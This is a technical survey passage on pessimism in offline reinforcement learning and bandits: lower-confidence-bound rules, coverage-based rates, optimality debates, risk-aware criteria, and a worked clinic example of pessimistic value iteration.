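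As before, the bound does not depend on the widths of the other actions, and it can be smaller when based on a well-covered action that is nearly as good as the best. If action i accounts for a share 1/Cᵢ of the log, the LCB rule's choice is worse than action i by at most about 2√(Cᵢ log(2NA)/N). If the best of the 10 treatments appears in only one record in 1,000, the bound based on it is too large to be useful, but if a treatment that is 0.05 worse accounts for half of the 10,000 records, the total loss is at most about 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. Sentenac and colleagues use a similar argument to compare the LCB rule with the logging policy as a whole, which matters when live decisions follow the logged data.

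None of this helps if the log has only a few records of each action. *Is Offline Decision Making Possible with Only Few Samples?* (2024) gives an example with 10,000 actions and one record of each. Half of the actions are good, with rewards uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5. The other half are bad, with normally distributed rewards of mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Each action's confidence interval is its recorded reward plus or minus 2.5, and the LCB guarantee would need at least 24 records per action.

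All widths are equal in this example, so the LCB, greedy and UCB rules all pick the action with the highest record. That action is almost certainly bad, because no good action can score above 1.5, while about seven of the 5,000 bad ones are expected to. The chance that none does is about 0.1 percent. The three rules therefore lose about 1, twice as much as picking an action at random. Someone who knew the shapes of the two reward distributions could do better from the same log by discarding every record above 1.5 and taking the highest one left, which would belong to a good action about 99 percent of the time. A confidence width based only on the number of records does not take those shapes into account.

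### Copying the most frequent action

For C* ≥ 2, no rule can improve on the LCB bound by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove this with two actions. The common one averages 1/2, and the rare one, which makes up 1/C* of the log, averages either 1/2 + d or 1/2 − d. Only the roughly N/C* records of the rare action help distinguish the two cases, and they are too few to do so reliably when d is about √(C*/N). Any rule must then have an expected loss of that order in at least one case. The proof requires C* ≥ 2 because the common action is best when the rare one averages 1/2 − d, so the common action's share, 1 − 1/C*, must also be at least 1/C*.

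Below 2, the best action accounts for more than half of the log, and a learner that knows this can simply choose the most frequent action. It makes a mistake only if the best action happens to fill half of the records or fewer. Rashidinejad and colleagues bound the probability by

exp(−N · ½ log(C*² / (4(C* − 1))))

For C* = 1.5, this is 0.3 percent with 100 records and less than 10⁻²⁵ with 1,000. The LCB bound for two actions and 1,000 records is still 0.23. The lower bound for C* below 2 also decays exponentially in N, but with a different exponent (0.69N against 0.059N when C* = 1.5).

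Choosing the most frequent action is a form of imitation that uses no reward data. It works only if whoever produced the log favoured the best action. If the best action makes up 40 percent of the log and a worse one 60 percent, C* is 2.5 and the rule almost always picks the worse action, with more data making this mistake more certain. The learner cannot detect this from action frequencies alone, since either a good or a bad action could make up 60 percent of the log.

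Rashidinejad and colleagues show that no single value of L in the penalty √(L/Nᵢ) gives the LCB rule the best rate both for C* = 1.5 and for C* = 6. The rule becomes greedy as L goes to zero, and it picks the most frequent action as L grows, because the penalty then outweighs the averages. At C* = 1.5, the loss on some problem is at least of order min(√L/N, 1/√N) · exp(−32L), so it can fall exponentially in a power of N only if L grows like a power of N. At C* = 6, the loss on some problem is at least of order √(L/N). With 10,000 records and L = 100, √(L/N) is 0.1, while 1/√N is 0.01.

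In the hard problem for C* = 6, the best action appears in a sixth of the records. Its penalty is larger than the other action's by at least √(L/(4N)). If the other action is worse by exactly this amount, the LCB rule picks that worse action at least half the time.

### A separate choice in each context

In a contextual bandit with S contexts, such as patient types, the LCB rule compares lower bounds separately within each context. Coverage now means that if context s occurs with probability w, the pair of s and its best action appears in the log with probability at least w/C*.

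Applying the earlier proof to each context gives a loss of order √(S·C*/N) + S/N, leaving out logarithms. This is too pessimistic when the log is nearly perfect. At C* = 1 the log contains only the best actions, and copying them gives S/N, while the bound still has the larger term √(S/N). Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the LCB rule achieves

√(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N

For 100 contexts, 100,000 records and C* = 1.01, the first expression is about 0.033 and the second about 0.004.

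The expected loss in a context is the size of the loss multiplied by the probability of a wrong choice. The earlier proof bounds only the size, by 2b⋆, and in effect assumes the rule always chooses wrongly. The improved bound also accounts for the probability, which requires separating the contexts by what the log contains.

If a context is not too rare and its best action is at least ten times as common as all the others together, that action's penalty is much smaller than theirs. The LCB rule then picks it with a probability so close to 1 that these contexts add only about 1/N⁹ to the loss, whether the gap is large or tiny. A proof that used only the size of the loss would still include the full 2b⋆ for these contexts.

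In the remaining common contexts, a wrong choice may be likely, so the proof bounds the size of the loss by 2b⋆. The best actions make up at least a fraction 1/C* of the log, which leaves at most 1 − 1/C* for all other actions. Contexts in which those other actions have a substantial share therefore account for at most a fraction 10(C* − 1) of all visits, which is small when C* is near 1. Summing 2b⋆ over those contexts gives the term √(S(C* − 1)/N).

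The term S/N comes from rare contexts. If a context turns up about once in N visits, there is a fair chance that its best action is missing from the log, so the learner has no basis for choosing it. Each such context adds about 1/N to the loss, and there may be S of them. With a single context, the chance of never seeing a common best action falls exponentially with N, which made the very fast rates of the previous setting possible.

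Choosing the most frequent action in each context is no longer safe even when C* is below 2. At C* = 1.2, a logging policy can take the right action everywhere except in contexts that make up nearly 20 percent of visits, where it takes a wrong action slightly more often than the right one. As the data grows, the loss then approaches 0.2 instead of zero. In general, it can stay at C* − 1. For two or more contexts, a matching lower bound shows that the LCB rule has the best possible rate for every C*, up to logarithmic factors, so the conflict between the ranges below and above C* = 2 disappears.

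The constants in the proof are too large for practical use. The penalty is √(2000 log(2SA/δ)/Nᵢ), about 63 times as wide as Hoeffding's inequality requires. With 100 contexts, five actions and 100,000 records, the penalty falls below 1 only after about 37,000 records of one action in one context. The algorithm would therefore choose an action with no records, which scores −1, over one with 1,000 records, which would score below −5. The theorem allows for this by counting such contexts as rare, but anyone using the rule would want a smaller penalty and a ban on actions that never appear in the data.

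### Why all three rules tie in the worst case

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, question whether results like these make pessimism the right choice. They fix the number of records of each action and study each rule's loss under the worst-case average rewards. No rule can guarantee a loss below the order of 1/√n, where n is the smallest of the counts. The LCB, greedy and UCB rules, and every rule in between, achieve this order up to a logarithmic factor. The paper bounds the loss by 12√(log(A/δ)/n) for any score that adds or subtracts up to one full width.

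The rules tie because the action with the fewest records could be the best, which the LCB rule tends to miss, or the worst, which the UCB rule tends to choose. Noise can cause the greedy rule to make either mistake. The width of that action's confidence interval limits all of these errors.

This doesn't contradict the coverage theorem of Rashidinejad and colleagues, which fixes how often the log contains the best action and lets everything else vary. With C* = 1.1, the best action cannot have the fewest records, which is the case that hurts the LCB rule most. Xiao and colleagues allow that case. Which analysis to use depends on whether the people who produced the log probably took good actions. That is plausible for experienced doctors choosing among familiar treatments, and less so when a promising treatment has only just become available.

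Xiao and colleagues also derive bounds for particular problems. They use the width bᵢ = √(2 log(A/δ)/Nᵢ), which allows for noisier rewards. For each rule, the expected loss is at most δ plus the minimum over actions i of the expression in the table.

| Rule | Expression for action i |
|---|---|
| LCB | Δᵢ + 2bᵢ |
| Greedy | Δᵢ + bᵢ + the largest width among actions worse than i |
| UCB | Δᵢ + 2 × the largest width among actions worse than i |

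The LCB rule needs many records of one good action. The UCB rule needs many records of every action worse than some good action, but it may have hardly any of the good action itself. The greedy rule needs enough records of both the good action and every worse one.

The UCB rule therefore does better when the log is full of bad actions. Suppose nine established treatments each cure 40 percent of patients and have 1,000 records, while a new one cures 60 percent and has four. If all the estimates are accurate and the failure probability is 5 percent, the one-choice widths are 0.055 for each established treatment and 0.87 for the new one. The lower bounds are then 0.35 and −0.27, so the LCB rule keeps an established treatment, with a regret of 0.20. The upper bounds are 0.46 and 1.47, so the UCB rule picks the new treatment. It would also do so if the new treatment's true and estimated cure rates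 were both 20 percent, so its success here depends on the new treatment being good.

Xiao and colleagues compare how often each rule has the smaller bound by giving m randomly chosen actions out of k unlimited data and every other action one record. The LCB rule has a smaller bound than the UCB rule unless the well-recorded actions are exactly the m worst. The probability of this exception is m!(k − m)!/k!, which is 1/2 for one action out of two but only 1/252 for five out of ten. The calculation compares upper bounds, and the rule with the smaller bound may not have the smaller actual loss.

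Xiao and colleagues therefore checked the ranking in simulations with 100 actions, whose average rewards fell from 1 in steps of 0.01 and whose noise had variance 1. They ran each rule 500 times per problem. The LCB rule did best when 30 percent of the data came from the best action and the other 99 shared the rest equally. It also did best when the favoured action was the tenth best, in line with the guarantee that it competes with any well-covered action. The UCB rule did best when the best action, or each of the ten best, had very few records and the other actions shared the data equally.

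With two actions, the LCB and UCB rules each did best on half of the problems. When a random half or quarter of the actions got 100 records each, the share of problems on which the LCB rule did best quickly approached 1 as the number of actions grew. This supports pessimism as a default when there are many actions, but only if the log's coverage is unrelated to how good the actions are or favours good ones. The result reverses if the log systematically leaves out the best actions.

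### Looking for a criterion that favours pessimism

In online learning, the lower bound of Lai and Robbins sets a standard for each problem, and good algorithms meet it on every problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can meet a comparable standard on every problem with logged data. They consider two actions with Gaussian rewards and only rules whose worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. The standard for each problem is the lowest loss that any of these rules achieves on it. Every rule's loss exceeds this standard on some problem by a factor that grows without limit as the amount of data increases.

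The proof uses two symmetric problems, with action 1 better in the first and action 2 better in the second. A rule that takes action 1 unless action 2 has a clear lead does very well on the first problem and worse on the second. A rule that favors action 2 in the same way has the opposite results. The greedy rule has the smallest maximum loss over the two problems, but on each problem it does far worse, in relative terms, than the rule that favors the better action.

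The losses are tiny in absolute terms. With 100 records of each action, the two problems in the proof have a gap of 1, and the greedy rule loses about 8 × 10⁻¹³ on average. A rule biased toward the better action by a tenth of that gap loses about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The ratio is around 200, but the difference is too small to notice in practice. The theorem rules out one way of ranking algorithms, but gives little reason to worry about the losses themselves.

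Xiao and colleagues propose a criterion that does separate the rules. They divide a rule's loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value when that action is already known. This difficulty is of order 1/√N⋆, where N⋆ is the number of records of the best action, so a rule does well if its loss is small whenever the best action has many records. With the number of actions held fixed, the ratio for the LCB rule is at most of order √log N.

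For the greedy and UCB rules, however, the ratio can grow without bound. If an action that is 0.1 worse than the best has only one record, the UCB rule still loses at least 0.05 on average and the greedy rule at least 0.046, even as more records of the best action make its value easy to estimate.

This justification is weaker than it may seem. The criterion weights problems by b⋆, which also appears in the LCB rule's own bound, so the rule should be expected to do well under it. The criterion also allows large losses when the best action has few records. Xiao and colleagues present it as a characterization of pessimism and do not argue that every decision-maker should adopt it. It suits someone who would accept missing an untested opportunity but not passing over an action that the records already show to be good.

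When a learner has prior knowledge of which average rewards are likely, its regret can instead be judged under a probability distribution over the unknown rewards. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) does this for problems where rewards are linear in an action's features. It calls reliance on lower confidence bounds "inherently flawed" for minimizing this kind of regret, and proposes an algorithm that directly minimizes an upper bound on it. The paper reports tighter guarantees and better experimental results than earlier Bayesian methods, most of which used lower bounds. The 10,000-action example shows how this can happen, since a learner that would otherwise almost certainly have chosen wrongly was almost certain to succeed once it knew the likely shapes of the rewards.

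### Criteria other than the average reward

A doctor may prefer a treatment with a slightly lower average benefit if its results vary less. Wan, Li and Wu (2026) extend the LCB rule to such preferences in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*. Their method covers criteria that combine the mean and variance, and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which averages over one tail of the distribution, such as the worst 5 percent of outcomes. It also covers the entropic risk measure, which weights rewards exponentially.

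For each policy π, Wan and colleagues estimate the whole distribution of rewards by reweighting the logged outcomes. They also compute R(π), a bound on the largest error, over all t, in the estimated probability that the reward is at most t. The method requires a criterion that changes by at most λ times this error, where λ is a constant. The learner computes the criterion from the estimated distribution, subtracts λR(π), and picks the policy with the highest result. By the same argument as for average rewards, the learner's loss is at most 2λR(π⋆), which depends only on how well the log covers the best policy, π⋆.

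If a policy takes actions that the logging policy never took in certain contexts, its penalty includes λ times the share of records from those contexts. A share of 3 percent adds 0.03λ to the penalty, so the policy remains a candidate. Wan and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method for average rewards that gives every such policy an infinite penalty and so has no guarantee when the best policy is among them.

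If the logging policy takes the best policy's action with at least some fixed probability in every context, the loss falls as 1/√N, up to logarithms, the same rate as for average rewards. A lower bound shows that this rate is the best possible for a class of criteria that includes the mean and CVaR. Wan and colleagues conclude that general risk criteria have no additional statistical cost, but this applies to the rate and leaves out λ. For rewards between 0 and 1, λ is 1 for the mean and 20 for CVaR over a 5 percent tail. The bound is then 20 times as large, and matching the guarantee for the mean would take about 400 times as much data. (Their formula for CVaR uses the upper tail, which for rewards means the best outcomes, but the lower tail has the same constant.)

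The method also assumes that the learner knows the logging policy's action probabilities. An online platform might know them, but a hospital usually would not. These constants apply only when rewards lie in a fixed range.

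## Logged data when actions have later consequences

When an action also changes the patient's condition, the learner has to estimate how good each later condition is. A single overestimate at a late step can then make every earlier action that leads there look good. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, apply the LCB rule to this problem by adding a penalty to value iteration, the standard method of finding a policy by working backwards from the last step. Their algorithm does the following for each step, starting with the last of the H steps:

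1. From the log, estimate the average reward of each action in each state and how often each next state follows.
2. Add the estimated reward to the average score of the next states. After the last step, this score is zero.
3. Subtract a width, which is larger for state-action pairs with fewer records.
4. Raise negative results to zero, and cap the others at the number of steps left (each reward is at most 1).
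5. In each state, choose the action with the highest score, and pass that score back to the step before.

### A two-step example

A clinic sees each patient twice. At the first visit it prescribes tablets or operates. Tablets always leave the patient stable and surgery always leaves them weak, but the learner knows this only from a log of 900 patients who took tablets and 101 who had surgery. At the second visit the patient gets one of two drugs, and the reward is 1 for a cure.

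| State at second visit | Drug | Patients | Cured in the log | True cure rate | Width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 1 | 700 | 60% | 60% | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Stable | 2 | 200 | 50% | 50% | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Weak | 1 | 100 | 30% | 30% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Weak | 2 | 1 | 100% | 10% | 1.66 | 0 |

The widths use the one-choice formula with a 5 percent failure probability across six averages, four at the second visit and two at the first.

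Value iteration without a penalty scores the stable state at 0.60. It scores the weak state at 1.00 because the only weak patient on drug 2 recovered. Surgery therefore scores 1.00 and tablets 0.60. The learned policy gives every patient surgery and then drug 2, which cures 10 percent. The best policy, tablets followed by drug 1, cures 60 percent, so the loss is 0.50.

With the penalty, the stable state scores 0.54 and the weak state 0.13. The first-visit widths are 0.06 for tablets and 0.16 for surgery, so tablets score 0.48 and surgery scores 0. The learner chooses tablets and drug 1 and has zero regret. It also does better than the doctors in the log, who cured 55 percent of their patients.

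The learner has to apply the penalty at both visits. If it subtracted a width only at the first visit, surgery would score 1.00 − 0.16 = 0.84 and tablets 0.54, so the learner would choose surgery. Surgery's width is small because it has 101 records, but the error comes from a drug that only one patient received at the second visit.

### Three parts of the loss

Jin and colleagues split the loss of any such algorithm into three parts. Let Q̂ₕ(s, a) be the score of action a in state s at step h, and V̂ₕ₊₁ the score of a state at the next step. Define

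ιₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V̂ₕ₊₁(next state)] − Q̂ₕ(s, a)

where r and the expectation use the true rewards and transitions. This is the error made at one step, taking the next step's scores as given. It is positive if the score is too low and negative if it is too high.

Write π̂ for the learned policy and π⋆ for the best one. The loss is the best policy's true value minus the learned policy's true value. Adding and subtracting the learned policy's score at the start gives two differences:

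loss = (score of π̂ − true value of π̂) + (true value of π⋆ − score of π̂)

The first difference is how much the learner overrates its own policy. At step h it equals −ιₕ plus the same difference at the next step, averaged over the states that π̂ really reaches. Following this to the end leaves the sum of −ιₕ along the learned policy's path. The second difference unrolls in the same way along the best policy's path, with one extra term at each step because π̂ may choose a different action there. The result is

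loss = −Σₕ E_π̂[ιₕ] + Σₕ E_π⋆[ιₕ] + Σₕ E_π⋆[Q̂ₕ(s, π⋆(s)) − Q̂ₕ(s, π̂(s))]

Jin and colleagues call the first sum spurious correlation, the second intrinsic uncertainty and the third optimization error. The third is never positive if the learner takes the highest-scoring action in every state. It can be positive when the maximization is only approximate, as it often is when there are many actions or the policy is a neural network.

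| Method | Error on the learned path | Error on the best path | Optimization error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.90 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| With penalty | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

Without the penalty, the learned policy has an estimated cure rate of 100 percent but an actual rate of 10 percent, a difference of 0.90. With the penalty, the estimate for the learned policy is 0.12 too low. That policy is also the best one, so the same 0.12 appears in the second column and the two errors cancel.

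When there is only one step, this reduces to the bandit inequality from the first section. The error on the learned path is then the overestimation of the chosen action's value, and the error on the best path is the underestimation of the best action's value.

The first part is called "spurious correlation" because the learned policy and the errors come from the same records. For a policy fixed before looking at the log, the errors in a plain average would cancel out in expectation. But the learner picks a policy for its high score, which is often due to a lucky error. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with actions that are all worth zero and have normally distributed noise. The first part is then the largest of the errors, which averages about 3.2 with 1,000 actions, one record each, and a noise variance of 1. The loss is still zero because every action is equally good, and the optimization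 error cancels the other parts. Overestimation causes a loss only when the overrated action is worse, as drug 2 is for weak patients.

### What a valid width guarantees

A width bₕ(s, a) is valid if, with high probability, it covers the error of the estimate in step 2 for every state, action and step at once. This is the clean event for an MDP. Before the penalty, the estimate is then within bₕ of the true one-step value, and after it the score is between 0 and 2bₕ too low:

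0 ≤ ιₕ(s, a) ≤ 2bₕ(s, a)

Raising negative scores to zero doesn't break this, since true values are never negative. Every ιₕ is at least zero, so the first part of the loss is at most zero whatever path the learned policy takes. The third is also at most zero, and the second is at most twice the widths along the best path:

loss ≤ 2 Σₕ E_π⋆[bₕ(s, a)]

In the clinic, this is 2 × (0.055 + 0.063), or about 0.24. It does not include the widths for surgery or the weak state.

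Validity is harder to achieve than in a bandit. The estimate in step 2 averages V̂ₕ₊₁ over the next states in the log, but V̂ₕ₊₁ was computed from the same log, so Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed function does not apply directly. This problem does not arise in the clinic example because there are only two possible next states. The estimate's error is then the error in one probability times the difference between two scores, so a bound on the error in the probability works for any scores between 0 and 1.

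For larger problems, Jin and colleagues work with linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of each state-action pair. One option is to make the confidence width large enough to cover every value function the algorithm could produce, which multiplies the width by a factor of order dH. Another is to split the log into H parts and use a separate part for each step. This reduces the factor to about √d·H but leaves each step with only 1/H of the data, so it helps when H is small compared with d. The first option also works with logs from doctors who changed their choices as results came in, as long as rewards and next states follow the same MDP throughout.

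### Why the second part cannot be removed

Jin and colleagues prove a lower bound with an MDP that has three states: a start, a good state and a bad state. The learner's choice at the start leads to the good state with a probability between ¼ and ¾, depending on the action, and otherwise to the bad state. The learner then stays there for the other H − 1 steps, earning 1 per step in the good state and 0 in the bad one. Either action 1 or action 2 is the best, and all the remaining actions are as poor as the worse of those two.

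Only the first choice matters, so this is a bandit problem whose gap is multiplied by H − 1. Suppose H is 11 and the log has 100 records of each of the first two actions. One action reaches the good state with probability 0.525 and the other with probability 0.475, but we don't know which is which. The better action has the worse record in about 24 percent of logs. No rule can choose the worse action less often than this in both possible cases, so in at least one of them the expected loss is at least 10 × 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.12. Being more or less cautious can't lower this bound because the log doesn't contain enough information to identify the better action more reliably.

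For any algorithm, there is an MDP and a log on which the average ratio of the algorithm's loss to the summed uncertainty along the best path is at least a fixed constant. Uncertainty here means the confidence width without its multiplier, roughly 1/√N for a state-action pair with N records. This is a worst-case result about noise. The LCB rule's deduction is a separate source of underestimation that a greedy learner doesn't have, and the theorem does not show that it is unavoidable. The theorem implies only that the loss from the deduction is at most the multiplier times the loss that noise would cause anyway in the worst case.

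The multiplier dH can be large. A small MDP with 20 states and two actions becomes a linear MDP with 40 features, one for each state-action pair. With ten steps, dH is 400 before constants and logarithms. The upper and lower bounds agree on how the loss depends on the records of the best path, but differ widely in how it depends on the size of the problem. The criterion also favours pessimism, for the same reason as the criterion of Xiao and colleagues in the previous section.

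### Rates under coverage

In an MDP, coverage C* compares how often the best policy visits each state-action pair with how often the log contains it, and takes the largest ratio. Adding up the widths then gives a rate. Suppose the log has K episodes of H steps, and the best policy is in state s at step h with probability d(s). The log contains about K·d(s)/C* records of the best action there, or more. Later rewards add up to at most H, so the width is about H·√(C*/(K·d(s))), leaving out logarithms. Averaging over the states the best policy visits gives

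Σₛ d(s) · H · √(C* / (K·d(s))) = H · √(C*/K) · Σₛ √d(s) ≤ H · √(S·C*/K)

because the square roots of S probabilities add up to at most √S. Over H steps the loss is of order H²·√(S·C*/K), so a loss of ε takes about H⁴·S·C*/ε² episodes.

A better width reduces the number of episodes needed by a factor of H. The width above allows for the largest possible spread of later rewards at every step, which cannot occur at every step. The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and H, so its variance over all H steps together is at most H²/4. Chen and colleagues use a Bernstein width, which replaces the range with the variance estimated from the log, and report that a version of the algorithm needs about H³·S·C*/ε² episodes. They also describe a simpler method that stores only the scores, with no model of the transitions, and updates one score per record in a single pass through the log. With a Hoeffding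 width, its guarantee requires H⁵·S·C*/ε² episodes, a hundred times as many when H is 10.

Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse infinite-horizon problems with discount factor γ. The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) replaces H, and N is the number of recorded transitions. They prove the following upper bounds for pessimistic value iteration, up to logarithmic factors.

| Coverage | Loss of pessimistic value iteration |
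|---|---|
| C* below 1 + 1/N | S / ((1 − γ)⁴·N) |
| C* of 1 + 1/N or more | √(S·C* / ((1 − γ)⁵·N)) |

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a lower bound of √(S(C* − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)) + S/((1 − γ)²N) for any algorithm. When C* is above about 1.1, C* and C* − 1 are of the same order, so their upper and lower bounds differ only in the power of the horizon. When C* is between 1 + 1/N and 1.1, the difference between C* and C* − 1 also matters, and they left this range open.

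With 100 states, γ = 0.9, ten million transitions and C* = 1.01, the upper bound is about 1.0 and the lower bound is about 0.011. The largest possible value of a policy is 10. The horizon accounts for a factor of about ten in the gap between the bounds, and the use of C* instead of C* − 1 accounts for another factor of about ten.

Later work removed the first of these factors. Chen and colleagues prove that pessimistic value iteration needs only about S·C*/((1 − γ)³ε²) transitions, a result they credit to Li and colleagues (2024). This lowers the upper bound in the example to 0.10. The Bernstein width removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the number of transitions, and using the whole log in every round of the calculation removes another. Rashidinejad and colleagues instead used fresh records in each round to keep the errors independent. To reuse the records, the newer proof compares the learner's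 scores with scores computed without those records.

The bound holds for every ε up to the largest possible value and requires no minimum log size. It holds even when the log is too small to estimate the whole transition model, which has about S²A unknown probabilities, because the model only needs to be accurate for the states and actions the best policy visits.

The second factor remains because the newer upper bound still contains C*, and the matching lower bound in the monograph assumes that C* is above 2. Together with the older lower bound, these bounds determine the rate up to logarithms for C* above 1.1, but not in the near-expert range. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that pessimistic value iteration is already optimal there. They support this with a small episodic MDP in which a variant of the algorithm achieves the dependence on C* − 1. A general proof would probably have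 to account for how rarely the rule chooses a wrong action, as their proof for separate contexts did.

### Early experiments

Buckman and colleagues compared four methods on a gridworld, a small board where the learner moves between squares. The first copied the logging policy, the second ran value iteration without a penalty, and the third subtracted a width based on the records. The fourth, which they call proximal, penalized policies for differing from the logging policy.

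In one experiment the log always had 2,000 transitions, and the logging policy varied from random to optimal. In another the logging policy acted optimally half the time and randomly the other half, and the log grew from one transition to 200,000. The theory predicts that copying works only if the logging policy is good, and that the greedy method works only if the log is varied enough to cover almost every policy. It also predicts that the width-based method does best overall and approaches the optimum as the log grows, while the proximal method stays short of it. Buckman and colleagues report that the trends agreed qualitatively with these predictions.

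They then trained neural networks on 500,000 transitions from each of four MinAtar games, which are simplified Atari games, again varying the logging policy from near-optimal to random. The greedy method did well on varied logs and badly on logs from a near-optimal player. Copying did better the closer the logging policy was to optimal. The pessimistic method imitated good players and improved on them somewhat when the log was more varied. In Freeway, however, it barely improved on copying, although the greedy method was nearly optimal on logs of intermediate randomness.

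The gridworld results are the more direct evidence for the LCB rule. In 2020 Buckman and colleagues knew of no usable width for neural networks except a trivial one that treats every departure from the log as maximally uncertain, and with that width the rule becomes the proximal method. Its penalty is

α × (difference from the logging policy) / (1 − γ)²

where α sets the strength, and the number of records does not appear. In the clinic, doctors gave drug 1 to 78 percent of stable patients. A policy that always gives it would pay the same penalty after a million patients as after 900. Buckman and colleagues also show that the proximal method becomes pure copying once α reaches 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, that leaves only strengths below 0.01 for anything other than imitation. A penalty that ignores how much data there is could account for the result in Freeway, but the experiment doesn't isolate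 the cause.

### How strong the penalty should be

If the learner subtracts only a fraction α of a valid width, the one-step error ιₕ lies between −(1 − α)bₕ and (1 + α)bₕ. Putting this into the decomposition gives

loss ≤ (1 + α) Σₕ E_π⋆[bₕ] + (1 − α) Σₕ E_π̂[bₕ]

The first sum is over the best path and the second over the learned path. A weaker penalty helps if the best path has few records, but the learned policy may then follow a path with even fewer.

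In the clinic, a learner with α above 0.24 chooses correctly, so a quarter of the full penalty is enough to discount the one lucky patient's result. The full penalty does no harm there, because the best path is also the one the data cover most thoroughly.

Now suppose that the true and logged cure rates of drug 1 for weak patients are both 70 percent, and everything else stays the same. Surgery followed by drug 1 is then the best policy, but the log has only 100 patients to support it, compared with 700 for tablets followed by drug 1.

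| Penalty strength α | Learned policy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | Surgery, drug 2 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 to 0.47 | Surgery, drug 1 | 0 |
| 0.47 to 1 | Tablets, drug 1 | 0.10 |

An intermediate level of caution is best, but too little is worse than too much because it leads to an almost worthless treatment, while too much leads back to the well-documented one.

The learner cannot find the right range from the log alone. If the true cure rate were 55 percent and the log showed 70 percent by luck, the full penalty would be right and a strength of 0.3 would lose 0.05. Buckman and colleagues point out that tuning α by trying out the resulting policies requires interacting with the environment, which the problem rules out.

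### Widths that are wrong

The guarantee requires valid widths, and a theorem ensures that widths computed from a table of counts are valid. A neural network has no count for a state it has never seen, so a common substitute is to train several networks on the same log and use the spread of their predictions as the width. The networks share their data and usually their design, so they can all predict similar wrong values for an action that the log hardly contains.

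Suppose a network in the original clinic example treats the two drugs as similar and gives drug 2 for weak patients a width of 0.17, the same as drug 1, instead of the correct 1.66. The other five widths are correct. Drug 2 then scores 0.83, surgery scores 0.67 and tablets still score 0.48, so the learner operates, gives drug 2 and loses 0.50, as it would with no penalty. In the decomposition, the error on the learned path rises from −0.12 to 0.57.

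One wrong width in six was enough because the learner selects actions with high scores, and an overrated action can score high when its width is too narrow. The penalty was meant to stop the learner from selecting lucky estimates, but the learner can also select actions whose penalty is too small. Widths that are right on average therefore give little protection. If each interval contains the true value with probability 95 percent, about 50 of 1,000 state-action pairs will have true values outside their intervals, and about half of those pairs will be overrated by more than their width. To be valid in the sense of Jin and colleagues, the widths have to cover all 1,000 pairs at once.

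If all widths are too narrow by the same factor, a larger α corrects them. Uneven errors are harder to correct. In the clinic example, multiplying every width by 1.9 would make the learner choose tablets again, but it would also loosen the regret guarantee from 0.24 to about 0.45, even though the widths on the best path were already correct. Widths that are too wide on the best path cause the opposite mistake, because they make the learner underestimate a good policy even more.

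More data can make a width less valid if the model is wrong. The width for a linear MDP assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in the chosen features. If they are not, the estimate settles on a value that is off by a fixed amount, while the width keeps shrinking. With the clinic's formula and a fixed error of 0.05, the width falls below the error after about 1,100 records. From then on the interval excludes the true value, and if the estimate is too high, the penalty is too small to correct it.

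## One group explores and a cautious group gets the lower-bound choice

If some patients volunteer for less certain treatments, a hospital's log grows every day, and the hospital can use it to treat patients who don't want to take part in experiments. Huang and colleagues call this arrangement tiered reinforcement learning. An optimistic learner chooses treatments for the volunteers, and a pessimistic one chooses for the cautious patients, who benefit from data that an LCB learner working alone would never collect.

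In the bandit version, one user from each group arrives in every round k. Both learners use the same averages mᵢ and pull counts Nᵢ, which come only from the volunteers:

- Volunteers get the action with the highest mᵢ + √(2α log f(k) / Nᵢ).
- Cautious users get the action with the highest mᵢ − √(2α log f(k) / Nᵢ).

Here f(k) = 1 + 16A²(k + 1)², and α is a constant above 1 that widens every interval. The volunteers try each action once in the first A rounds. Leaving out the cautious group's results simplifies the proof, and Huang and colleagues say the guarantee still holds, with minor changes, if the learner uses them.

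An action's penalty grows with log k and shrinks as its count rises. A lone LCB learner never raises the count of an action it neglects, so that action's penalty keeps growing. Here the volunteers keep taking the best action, so its count grows much faster than log k and its penalty shrinks.

### Why the cautious group's regret stops growing

The proof has two lemmas. The first concerns the LCB rule and extends the inequality Δᵢ ≤ 2b⋆ from the best action to any better action j. If all intervals hold, the rule can take action i over action j only if Δᵢ − Δⱼ ≤ 2bⱼ. Inserting the width and solving for the count shows that this is impossible once

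Nⱼ ≥ 8α log f(k) / (Δᵢ − Δⱼ)²

After that, apart from an exact tie, the rule takes action i only if the interval of i or j has failed. Each failure has probability at most 1/f(k)^α, which is below 1/k^(2α), so the rule takes action i with probability at most 2/k^(2α). The intervals are wide enough that these bounds hold even though the pull counts are random. Hoeffding's inequality gives f(k)^(−4α) for each possible count, and summing over at most k counts gives less than f(k)^(−α).

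The second lemma shows that UCB gives the better actions enough pulls. Suppose a worse action i has at least k/λ pulls by round k. Just before the pull that brought it to that number, it already had almost k/λ pulls, so for large enough k its confidence width was at most half its gap. UCB could then have chosen it only if a confidence interval had failed. The failure probabilities over all the rounds in which this could have happened sum to at most 2/k^(2α−1). That pull may have come as early as about round k/λ, when f was much smaller, but the factor 16A² in f compensates for this for every λ up to 4A.

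This lemma allows a worse action a fixed share of all rounds, though UCB normally takes one only about log k times. This looser bound holds with very high probability, which a bound on the expected count would not ensure. An expected count of order log k still permits a probability of order (log k)/k that the worse action has half the pulls, and these probabilities sum to infinity over all rounds.

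Take two actions with a gap of 0.2 and α = 1.1. The better action needs 8 × 1.1 × log f(k) / 0.04 = 220 log f(k) pulls. At round 10,000, log f(k) is about 22.6, so the requirement is about 4,970 pulls, just under half the rounds. The second lemma's argument with λ = 2 also starts to work at about this point, so the better action has at least half the pulls except with probability 0.00003. (The constant in the published lemma is four times as large, which leaves room for later steps and would delay the start to about round 45,000.)

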